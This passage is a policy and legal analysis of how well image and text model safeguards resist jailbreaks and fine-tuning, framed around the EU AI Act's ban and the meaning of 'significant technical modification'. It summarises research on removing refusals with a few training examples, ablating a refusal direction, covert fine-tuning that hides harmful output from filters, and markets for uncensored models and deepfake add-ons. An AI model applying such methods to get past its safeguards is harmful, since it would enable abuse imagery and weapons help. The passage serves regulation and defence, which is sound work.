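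Most of the figures outside nudity are estimates. The researchers multiplied the judge's success rate by the share of flagged pictures that people had confirmed in a sample. In some cases, only one person had checked the sample. For self-injury and graphic violence on DALL·E 3, they used a different language model to write the prompts because the usual one's prompts had produced too few violations. This switch can't explain DALL·E 3's low violation rates in those categories, since a weaker prompt writer would have made them even lower.

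OpenAI may have put more effort into sexual content because it carries greater legal risk. The newer models may also be better at drawing convincing wounds. In either case, a regulator can't assume a new version is safer because the old one was safe, and a good result for one kind of content is weak evidence about another.

GPT-Image-2 also has two moderation settings, and the table shows results for the stricter one, which is the default. Developers can choose the other, which *RISE* describes as much more permissive. If a provider offers both, tests of the default alone don't show how the product behaves for every customer.

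### Why other image tests give higher figures

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tested two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, with two published jailbreak methods. The results were far worse than those in *RISE*. In the worst case, Nano Banana Pro stayed safe for 54 per cent of requests and Seedream 4.5 for under 20 per cent, according to the project's website, *A Safety Report*.

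One of the two methods was PGJ, which the White Circle researchers had also tried. In their tests, it succeeded 96 per cent of the time against a model on their own computers and never against DALL·E 3. An authority that compared Google's 46 per cent failure rate in one study with its 9.5 per cent in the other would therefore learn almost nothing about whether Google had improved.

Seedream 4.5 refused more requests than Nano Banana Pro, but its pictures were more harmful when its filters failed. A jailbreak success rate alone does not show this difference, which also matters for legal purposes. A system that occasionally produces a slightly revealing picture could have the same rate as one that occasionally produces hard-core pornography.

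Choi and Seo (2026) tested political image generation with 240 prompts involving 36 public figures. OpenAI's GPT image models blocked every prompt in its original wording, but up to 86 per cent succeeded after the researchers disguised them.

Choi and Seo also propose a layered defence, which cut the success rate to 11 per cent. The improvement is large, but they designed the defence against their own kind of attack, and an attacker who knew about it would try something else.

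### Classifiers that make text jailbreaks expensive

The best evidence that safeguards can make misuse difficult comes from text models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic used it mainly against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

The developers first write a "constitution", a list of what the system should and should not answer. They then use language models to produce many artificial examples from the list, some harmful and some harmless, and train a prompt filter and an output filter on them. The output filter runs while the model is still writing, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through. If the developers discover a new threat, they can change the list and retrain the filters.

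In the first large test, outside experts spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version. None found a universal jailbreak that made it answer most of the test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. However, that version also blocked too many harmless requests. A later version increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 per cent more computing power. It would be misleading to quote the 3,000 hours and the low refusal rate together as the performance of one system, because they come from different versions.

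In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack the later version in a public demonstration with eight levels of difficulty. Anthropic reported that four people passed all eight levels within a week and that one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, present a successor with three main changes:

- One filter reads the question and the answer together, because an answer that looks harmless alone may be harmful as a reply to a particular question.
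- A cheap filter checks all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one.
- Some of the filtering uses simple programs that read the model's internal activity, which costs very little.

The new system refused 0.05 per cent of requests in real traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that is 5,000 refusals, some of them presumably correct. It needed one fortieth of the computing power of a simpler design in which the expensive filter checks everything. (That is a comparison with the team's own starting point, not with the 2025 system.)

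Testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. If the chance of success was the same in every hour, this result implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that finding such an attack takes an average of at least about 570 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. But an attack that got full answers to seven questions, or slightly vaguer answers to all eight, would not count as a success, even though it might help someone build a weapon.

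Anthropic also has a financial interest in these results because it sells the models the filters protect. But the test was adaptive, since the testers knew they were attacking a protected system and could change their methods as they learned about it.

### What outside testers find

The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of testing. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reports that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

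A fortyfold increase from ten minutes is a big improvement, but it still comes to less than seven hours, which is one working day for a skilled attacker. Anthropic's 1,700 hours without a complete success look far better. Both figures may be right, since the testers attacked different systems and defined success differently. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that protection varies substantially between developers and between kinds of misuse. A company may defend its model heavily against questions about biological weapons and only lightly against other requests.

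Cisco, a technology company that sells security products, found wide variation in how often attacks succeeded against the 15 closed models it tested for *Proprietary Problems*. Single-message attacks succeeded 2 to 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could continue the conversation and adapt, the range was 8 to 88 per cent. The success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, from 3 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.4, and by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro. But Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in longer conversations than against single messages, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

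When the testers switched on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, in which the model works through a request before answering, the jailbreak success rate in longer conversations fell by 45 percentage points. Users of a product built on Grok may not know which mode it uses.

Defences that do well in their developers' tests often fail against an attacker who studies them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

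Many of the 12 were research prototypes, and a hosted service combines several layers, so attacks will not necessarily succeed 90 per cent of the time against every commercial product. But the finding casts doubt on the 11 per cent that Choi and Seo report for their own defence.

### Safeguards that change between versions

A hosted service changes often, and the user may not notice. In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested six image generators by asking for fake pictures and documents about elections, and all six produced some. In September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) concluded that users could easily bypass the models' election safeguards. The center repeated the tests in October, shortly before the American midterm elections.

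Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real improvements. According to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026), two others had made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest had changed little.

OpenAI was the company that improved. In the spring, ChatGPT occasionally made realistic fakes, but in October it responded to prompts about election fraud with cartoons. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that OpenAI also removed a difference between two versions of the product. In the first tests, the slower version refused to remove a watermark from a fake government memo, while the faster version removed it on request.

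Meta AI changed in the opposite direction. In April it refused to make a fake executive order on postal voting, and in October it made one, although some of the text was garbled. A refusal in one month therefore does not guarantee a refusal six months later, but the change is weak evidence that Meta's safeguards had become worse. If the system had complied with that prompt half the time in both months, this exact result would have had a one-in-four chance of occurring. The testers would have needed to send the prompt many times in each month to tell a real change from chance.

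Google's Gemini changed in a different way. Its pictures were more realistic than in the spring and no longer had a visible watermark, although they kept an invisible one. These changes make a fake more convincing, but Gemini was no more likely to produce one than before. The title of the October report therefore overstates what these two cases show.

Some apparent refusals also gave little protection. Ahmed describes how the image generator Runway left out the one detail that made a scene look like fraud, and Gemini then added it. Runway had not produced the forbidden picture, and Gemini had been asked only for a small edit. Tests of an editing function should therefore include pictures from other companies' generators.

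Few election fakes are illegal under the laws discussed here. The tests still matter for those laws because the same companies change their nudity filters through updates to the same products. A test report describes one version, so the provider needs a new report after a major update.

### What a regulator can expect today

A regulator can expect a hosted service to resist attacks that are already public. DALL·E 3, released in 2023, withstood three older methods that had succeeded at least 92 per cent of the time on the White Circle researchers' own computers. If a hosted image service still fails against such well-known methods, its provider is behind the state of the art, which is one of the conditions in recital 12 of the EU law.

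It can also expect the provider to have attacked its own system with a method that adapts. The 4,000 pictures that *RISE* used per system would cost about $160 at four cents each. Running the language model and paying human reviewers would cost more, but the total is modest for any company that sells an image generator. A useful report would give separate results for each kind of forbidden content and each mode or moderation setting that customers can choose.

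Expectations should differ between text and images, though the difference is less simple than it looks from the figures. For weapons instructions, a regulator can reasonably ask a leading company for safeguards that take experts days or weeks to defeat. For pictures of naked people, the published evidence shows only that a determined attacker succeeds against a good system on a few per cent of prompts.

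Part of this gap is justified. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers, so a filter that misses one may still stop the project. But a single intimate picture does its full harm as soon as someone shares it. Lawful pictures also resemble forbidden ones more closely. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the filter had blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle, and others wrote that they could no longer make swimwear advertisements. Such complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they show that a provider that tightens an image filter risks blocking lawful pictures.

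The rest of the gap probably reflects how much companies have invested. Cisco's results show that text models can be very easy to misuse outside the few subjects their developers defend most heavily. Some of Anthropic's methods, such as following a filter that uses little compute with one that uses more, do not depend on the output being text. A regulator should therefore be sceptical if a provider argues that images are simply harder, and should ask what the provider has tried.

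A provider's response to reports is easier to judge than its failure rate. Mindgard's researchers reported their ChatGPT jailbreak to OpenAI in May 2026 and received only an automated reply before they went to the press, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they easily got around the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it, and says it continues to monitor the problem and add protections. Under the EU's duty to correct reported misuse, OpenAI's response in the weeks before the BBC contacted it would be hard to defend if the pictures were of a kind the ban covers.

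### Why "never jailbroken" cannot be the standard

A British government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, confirms that every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. A simple legal requirement that nobody has ever jailbroken the system would make all of them illegal, including those that took 40 times longer to defeat than their predecessors.

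The standard would also give providers a strong reason to stop testing. Anthropic learned of a universal jailbreak because it invited the public to look for one. A company that had tested nothing and banned outside researchers would have a clean record, at least until someone published an attack. If providers stopped testing, regulators would lose the evidence they need most.

A law that allowed no failures when the output is CSAM would amount to a capability test, and no provider of a general image generator could comply with it by improving its filters. Some people will reply that no such failure is acceptable, which is right as a moral judgement about the pictures.

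The test results support xAI's argument in the Dutch case that no provider can stop all abuse, but they also show that some safeguards work much better than others. On the same search, Leonardo.ai failed on 40 per cent of prompts and GPT-Image-2 on 1.5 per cent. A provider with a 40 per cent failure rate can't excuse it on the grounds that the better system also fails sometimes.

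## Removing refusals by changing the model

A jailbreak works only until the provider fixes the fault that it exploits. Someone who can change the model's parameters can instead train the refusals out once, and the model then answers plain requests for as long as they keep the copy. With open-weight models this takes so little effort that public websites offer thousands of altered copies. Under the EU ban, a provider is responsible only for foreseeable output that users can get without "significant technical modification", so its responsibility for an altered copy's output depends largely on whether the change counts as significant.

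### Why refusals come off easily

A language model learns grammar, chemistry and how to argue from trillions of words. It then learns to refuse from a far smaller set of examples, and this training removes hardly any of its earlier knowledge. A little training in the opposite direction is enough to undo the refusals, without teaching the model chemistry again.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, making an opening such as "I'm sorry, but" very likely after a forbidden request. If the answer begins in some other way, the model tends to continue much as it would have without that training. Further training therefore only has to change how answers begin in order to remove refusals.

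Many open-weight image models have no refusal training to remove. Their developers rely on data cleaning or a separate filter program, or use no safeguard. Someone who wants forbidden pictures from such a model deletes the filter or teaches the model a concept that the developer left out. Creţu and colleagues taught their filtered models such a concept by fine-tuning them on 1,000 pictures of children.

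### Ten examples and a single direction

The best-known experiment on removing refusals is by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's service, and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 on their own computers. They sent each fine-tuned model 330 forbidden requests. The table gives the share of requests that produced a clearly harmful answer.

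| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example version of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents to make. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the researchers counted only those with the worst of five grades. GPT-4 surely made some mistakes, but those mistakes can't explain a rise from 2 to 89 per cent.

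The same researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary public dataset of instructions and answers, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5 to about 32 per cent. An honest company that trains a model to write product descriptions may therefore weaken the model's refusals without knowing it, so it should repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that refusals can be removed without fine-tuning. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that, in each, one direction largely controlled refusal. A language model's internal state as it runs is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern in that list. When the researchers blocked this direction, the models stopped refusing most forbidden requests, and when they added it, the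 models refused harmless ones.

They also made the change permanent by editing the parameters, and tested the edited models on 159 forbidden requests. The Llama 2 models complied with between 61 and 80 per cent. When the researchers put Meta's standard safety instructions in front of each request, this fell to between 4 and 23 per cent, because the edited models still followed instructions. But whoever runs the model can leave the instructions out, so they offer little protection in practice. The Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with roughly three quarters or more either way. Scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed, though the edited models did worse on a test of truthfulness.

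Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later corrected the idea that refusal depends on a single direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they found several independent directions that each affect refusal, which means there are more ways to switch refusals off. Hobbyists have since written programs that automate the edit, and altered models have become ordinary research tools. The White Circle researchers used one to write the prompts for *RISE*.

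### How common altered models are

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 collections of files on public websites that contained text models with weakened or removed safeguards. The 20 altered models he tested complied with an average of 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19 per cent for unaltered models. Many of the collections are copies or repackaged versions of the same few models, so there are fewer independent alterations, but a user needs only one that works.

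The market for add-on files, or LoRAs, is larger and more specialised for image models. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people in *Deepfakes on Demand*. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Nearly all were on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Of the 2,000 studied more closely, 96 per cent depicted women, and there was no sign that the women had consented. Some were celebrities, while others had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Making such an add-on took as few as 20 pictures and about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

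Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons. They relied on names, tags and descriptions, so they counted models meant to depict real people, a broader group than models meant to undress them. Many descriptions indicated a sexual purpose, even though Civitai's rules forbade sexual pictures of real people. The count leaves out add-ons shared privately.

Newer figures are higher. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after changing its policy in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That number comes from two researchers at the University of Zurich, whose *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026) describes how the same technique serves both artists and people who make deepfakes. The market probably grew between the two counts, but the first count depended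 on how uploaders had labelled their files, which may explain part of the difference.

After the deletion, users uploaded about 5,000 of the files again to Hugging Face, the largest website for open-weight models, under names such as "Test model". The Zurich researchers had a digital fingerprint of each deleted file, which would let a website recognise exact copies under any name. When journalists asked about the uploads, Hugging Face encouraged people to report such content to the company, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Reporting works badly if a file's name doesn't indicate what the file does.

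A test from July 2026 suggests that many users don't need an altered model to produce forbidden pictures. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Spaces, small apps that run in a browser on Hugging Face. They gave the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a person, with one plain request to make that person topless. Seven did so. They also used a language model to review the code of popular Spaces for making images or video, and found output filters in 3 per cent and prompt filters in none. They did not examine whether anybody had altered the nine models. If the developers released them in this state, users can produce such pictures without any modification.

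The same researchers set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests for a week and always returned an error message. Of 1,081 different requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those asked the Space to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. About one sexual request in 15, or roughly 50 in all, concerned a child. The researchers regard 73 per cent as a minimum, because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. But the figure may overstate the share of users who want such pictures, because the errors gave determined users a reason to reword their requests and try again, and the researchers deliberately did not record who sent each request.

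Websites that host models could do more to find the worst ones. In August 2026 the same group built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can produce intimate images of real people, and ran it on Hugging Face, according to an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026). Models trained on illegal pictures are harder to find, because testers aren't allowed to generate such pictures. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several kinds of evidence from inside the model, but leaves controlled experiments to later work.

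### Fine-tuning on the provider's computers

Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private version of the model on its own computers. The provider can screen the examples, test the finished version, filter its answers, and delete it if the customer abuses it.

Screening stops careless customers more reliably than skilled ones. Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught it to obey, and its rate of harmful answers rose to 87 per cent. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) used 340 examples to bypass the refusals of the stronger GPT-4, with a success rate of 95 per cent.

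Halawi, Wei and colleagues (2024) went further in *Covert Malicious Finetuning* by disguising the harmful part of their training data so that each example looked harmless to a screener. The resulting version of GPT-4 followed harmful instructions 99 per cent of the time if the user disguised them in the same way. It also disguised its answers, which hid them from the output filter. It responded normally to ordinary requests, so a standard safety test would not have revealed the change.

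These results come from 2023 and 2024, and providers have had time to respond. The attack by Halawi and colleagues would probably be harder with pictures, because the model would have to learn to scramble an image so that the customer could unscramble it. A provider can also limit fine-tuning to customers whose identity it has checked. Still, a regulator should not accept "we screen the training data" as sufficient evidence, and should ask how the provider tests and monitors the fine-tuned versions.

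### Attempts at lasting protection

Researchers have tried to build open-weight models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. One approach is tamper-resistant training. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjusts the parameters so that this attack would fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported that safeguards made in this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. (At each step, the attacker's computer processes a small batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly.)

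The protection depended on details of the test. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the attacks with small changes, such as a different random order of the examples or different training settings, and some of these changes defeated the safeguards. A developer can simulate only the attacks it thinks of before release, while an attacker can try any number of methods afterwards, and no provider can lock their account.

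Data filtering has been harder to undo, at least for specialised knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained text models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing power needed for training. The researchers then fine-tuned the models, as an attacker might, on biological-threat texts for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (pieces of words). The filtered models still showed much less knowledge of the subject than unfiltered ones. They resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by earlier methods, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities.

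This protection has two limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it into the request, for example with a search tool. Also, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, so a well-funded attacker could train them on much more.

In the image experiments of Creţu and colleagues, by contrast, 1,000 pictures almost undid the filtering. The difference is probably due to what the attacker has to supply. Knowledge about biological weapons consists of many separate facts, and good texts about them are hard to find. Pictures of children or naked adults are easy to find, and the model needs only enough of them to learn a visual concept. Data filtering is therefore a promising safeguard against weapons instructions but a poor one against intimate images.

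Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it assumed that someone would remove their refusals and measured how dangerous the result would be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still performed below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, it did slightly better than other open-weight models.

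This is a fair way to test an open-weight model, because it measures what users will actually have. But OpenAI's conclusion depends on a comparison with mid-2025 models, and it concerns risks that only unusually capable models pose. The same method can't show that an image generator is safe, because even a mediocre model can make a convincing nude of a classmate, and the victim is harmed just as much if other models could have made it too.

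### What counts as a significant technical modification

The European Union's amendment uses the phrase "significant technical modification" twice without defining it, although it adds definitions for small companies and changes the one for safety components. Article 5 covers forbidden output that is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring" such a modification, and Recital 12 requires safeguards to hold against foreseeable circumvention "without" one. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, and authoritative interpretation is up to the EU's Court of Justice, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains.

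The phrase matters most for open-weight models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows that the AI Act exempts many systems under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under Article 5. A developer that gives its system away can therefore break the ban, unless the system produces the forbidden output only because someone else has significantly changed it.

A court could measure significance in at least four ways:

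- **Skill:** whether an ordinary user could make the change.
- **Cost:** how much money and time the change takes.
- **Computing power:** how much computation the change needs, compared with the original training.
- **Change in function:** how differently the system works afterwards.

The table shows whether five common changes would be significant under each reading.

| Change | Skill | Cost | Computing power | Change in function |
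|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a setting | No | No | No | No |
| Deleting a bundled filter | Rarely | No | No | Disputed |
| Loading a downloaded add-on | No | No | No | Depends on the add-on |
| Running someone else's altered copy | No | No | No | Usually |
| Training one's own | Usually | Rarely | No | Usually |

#### Computing power and cost

One argument for a test based on computing power is that it has a precedent in the Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models. The guidelines address the related question of when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission asks whether the company has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It presumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the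 original training.

Removing refusals takes far less than a third of the original training. Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens. An attacker who trains it on 100 examples of 500 tokens each, five times over, uses 250,000 tokens, or about one eight-millionth of the original training. Even the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 1/1,800 of the original training. Under a strict one-third rule, almost no alteration would count as significant, and the condition in Article 5 would have practically no effect.

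For the Commission, the one-third compute threshold is "merely an indicative criterion", as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out, and the main question is how far the modification changes the model. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen fairly small fine-tuning runs quickly and materially change what a model can do. *The regulation of fine-tuning* proposes a hybrid test in which computing power is only one element. The Commission's guidelines also interpret different words for a different purpose, so they are at most an analogy.

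The text gives even less support to a test based on cost. Article 5 mentions neither money nor time, and the results of such a test would change every year as computers became cheaper. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo reversed the model's behaviour for less than 20 cents, so a cheap change isn't necessarily a small one. A low price does make a change more foreseeable, but that is a separate condition.

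#### Skill and change in function

Whether a modification is "significant" could depend on the skill it takes or on how much it changes the model's function. The argument for skill is that the ban is meant to stop tools that make abuse easy, and that Article 5 is concerned with what it takes to produce the forbidden output. If any teenager can make a change by following a short video, it seems odd to call it significant. But the word "significant" describes the modification, not the person who makes it. Minnesota's legislators wanted to judge tools by the user's ability, so they exempted services that require "technical skill", but the EU text has no such wording.

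A change in function fits the rest of the sentence better, because Article 5 makes a provider responsible if the system's own design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions lead to the forbidden output. If a user has substantially changed those features, the pictures come from a different system.

However, this reading should not make a change significant merely because the system blocked a picture before the change and delivers it afterwards. Every successful circumvention has that effect, and recital 12 assumes that people can circumvent safeguards without a significant modification. The change has to make a more substantial difference, such as adding a new ability or altering behaviour that the provider had trained into the model. In borderline cases, the skill needed to make the change is useful evidence, because a change that users routinely make with standard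 software is more likely to be part of normal use.

#### The five cases

Changing a setting is not a technical modification. A customer who selects a permissive moderation mode offered by the provider, such as the one OpenAI offers with GPT-Image-2, is using a function of the product. The provider has to make sure its safeguards are adequate in that mode too.

It is harder to say whether deleting a bundled filter is a significant change. Stable Diffusion comes with an output filter, called a safety checker, which anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out. Köver writes that a person who removes safeguards from an open model in a targeted way has made a new system, but she cites no provision for this, and the amendment contains no such rule. The better view is that the deletion is usually not significant, because the generator still works exactly as its developer supplied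 it and the change is a clear example of the circumvention that recital 12 describes. If the deletion did count as significant, a developer could satisfy the law with a filter that it expected most abusers to delete. The answer might be different if the filter was so closely built into the model that removing it took expert work.

Whether a downloaded add-on significantly modifies a model depends on what it adds. If the model already draws realistic nudes and the add-on only makes the pictures sharper, the modification is minor, because the base model could produce the forbidden material anyway. If the developer removed all nudity from the training data and the add-on teaches it again, the modification is significant, because the add-on supplies the missing ability, even though loading the file takes two clicks. An add-on for one person's face adds something essential if the model can't otherwise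 depict that person, but very little if the model can already copy a face from an uploaded photograph. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, argues that someone who makes an add-on for undressing people is the provider of a forbidden system, which is a separate question from whether the base model's developer has broken the law.

A person who runs someone else's altered copy does not modify the model themselves. If only the skill required mattered, the original developer would be responsible for the output of every shared altered copy, however much it had been changed, because downloading a file is easy. The court should therefore consider all the changes between the original and the copy, whoever made them. Training the refusals out is probably a significant modification as regards the original developer. But an authority that examines the altered copy as a system in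 its own right would find that it needs no modification to produce the forbidden content.

Training one's own version of a model is the clearest case of a significant modification. The user changes the model's parameters and either adds an ability or removes behaviour that the developer had put there. Article 5 requires both that the output is foreseeable and that producing it doesn't need a significant modification, so foreseeability alone is not enough. A few rounds of training that leave the model's abilities and refusals unchanged would not count as a significant modification.

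Fine-tuning through a provider's own service deserves different treatment because the provider sells the training as a function, runs it on its own computers and can inspect the result. A customer who uploads ten examples has used the product as supplied, at least if the provider did nothing to detect what the examples would do. A court could well decide that the system's "user-facing functionalities" include this service.

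#### An objection to this reading

Critics of open-weight models could object that this reading rewards weak refusals. A developer could train a model to refuse, know that users will remove the refusals within days, and still have a defence because each user had to make a significant modification. The objection is partly right, because the evidence from Qi, Arditi and their colleagues shows that refusal training gives an open-weight model little lasting protection. Programs that automate the removal have made the modification easier, but it still changes the model's function just as significantly.

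But the defence is available only if the model refuses to produce forbidden pictures before anyone has changed its parameters, and an authority can delete the bundled filter before testing this. If the seven image-editing models that failed the July test were tested as their developers had released them, those developers could not rely on this defence.

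## Who is responsible after someone else removes the safeguards

Suppose a company releases an open-weight image model that can edit photographs and refuses to undress people. A hobbyist trains the refusals out and uploads the altered copy to a site for sharing models. A user downloads it and makes a nude picture of a colleague. Four parties have contributed to the picture, and EU law treats each of them differently:

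| Party | Main duty in EU law | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Release the system with adequate safeguards and correct known misuse | Whether model weights alone are an AI system |
| Person who removes the refusals | Not to market a system that makes forbidden material | Whether a hobbyist's free upload counts as marketing |
| Hosting site | Remove illegal files once it knows of them | Whether the altered model is an illegal file |
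| User | Not to use a system to make forbidden material | The AI Act leaves out private use |

### Whether model weights are an AI system

Article 5 of the AI Act applies to AI systems, not to models. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* explains that, under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Read literally, this means that a company that publishes only a model's weights has not put an AI system on the market. The ban would then apply to whoever builds the weights into an app, not to the company, even if the model readily edits photos to make people appear nude.

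But developers rarely publish weights alone. They usually add the program that runs the model, an example script and often an online demonstration. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, without mentioning a user interface. A package that turns a typed sentence into a picture as soon as someone installs it fits this definition well. Recital 12 of the European Union's amendment mentions "open-source releases" when it describes how providers should correct misuse. The legislators therefore expected the ban to cover some open releases, although they may have been thinking of complete programs.

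A court would probably treat weights with working code as a system and a weights file alone as a model. This gives developers a bad incentive, because a company could leave out the code, wait for volunteers to write it and argue that it never supplied a system.

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models would not fill this gap, because most of them would not help the colleague in the picture. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Its provider must document the model, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers must assess and reduce risks only if the model has "systemic risk", which the Commission presumes when training took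 more than 10²⁵ operations.

### Why the open-source exemption does not reach the ban

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems because open software supports research and because outsiders can inspect it, which makes some paperwork less necessary. The exemption does not cover practices banned by Article 5. Neither reason for the exemption applies to a tool whose output is illegal. Access to an undressing app's code does not help the people shown in its images, and if the exemption applied, the app's seller could escape the ban by publishing the code.

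An open-source image generator with adequate safeguards does not fall under Article 5, so it keeps the exemption. Developers of open general-purpose models also have a separate exemption, mainly from the duty to write technical documentation. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the Commission accepts that an open-source licence may contain specific safety terms that reasonably restrict dangerous uses. A developer can therefore forbid using the model to undress people in images without losing this second exemption. The hobbyist will probably ignore such a term, but it gives the hosting site a simple reason to remove the altered copy and may give the developer a claim against the hobbyist.

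### When the person who removes the refusals becomes a provider

A hobbyist who trains the refusals out of a model and publishes an "uncensored edition" under a username has plausibly become the provider of a new system. If so, the system is very likely illegal, because it has no safeguards and nudes of real people are a foreseeable result without further modification. This is true even if the hobbyist wanted to make only legal erotica.

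The AI Act has a detailed rule on modification only for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Whoever substantially modifies such a system becomes its provider. Article 5 has no such rule, so an authority has to rely on the general definition of a provider.

According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Act mentions that modifying a general-purpose model can turn it into a new one, but does not specify when this happens. The Commission's guidelines address this and include an indicative threshold of a third of the original computing power.

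The hobbyist is far below that threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine who has marketed a forbidden system. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines interpret the Act specifically for the obligations of general-purpose model providers, so they help determine who must document a model and summarise its training data. Someone can market a forbidden system after very little further training of a model.

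A bigger obstacle is that, under the AI Act, a person makes a system available on the market only by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's general guide to EU product law treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as non-commercial. Someone who gives away one file may therefore not be engaged in commercial activity, though someone who sells subscriptions or takes paid requests for altered models clearly is. The ban also covers "putting into service", which includes supplying a system directly to a deployer for first use, but a private person who downloads the file is not a deployer.

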